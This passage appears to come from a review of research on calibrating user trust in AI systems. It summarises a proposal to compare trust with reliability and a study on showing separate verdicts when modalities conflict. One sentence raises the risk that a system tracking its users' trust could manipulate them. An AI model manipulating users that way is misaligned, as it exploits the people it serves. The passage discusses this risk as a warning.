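High trust can also be justified, because some models are right far more often than their users. Srinivasan and Thomason acknowledge this and suggest comparing trust with the system's reliability instead of using a fixed threshold. They also warn that a system that tracks its users' trust could manipulate them, and recommend telling them about the tracking.

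*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* proposes showing separate verdicts only when they conflict, so that agreement can't persuade people to follow errors. This might only partly work, because users who knew the rule could infer agreement when no separate verdicts appeared. It would also do little good if people kept ignoring the conflicts. The study therefore suggests telling users how much less reliable the system is when its verdicts conflict, if tests on real cases show a difference.
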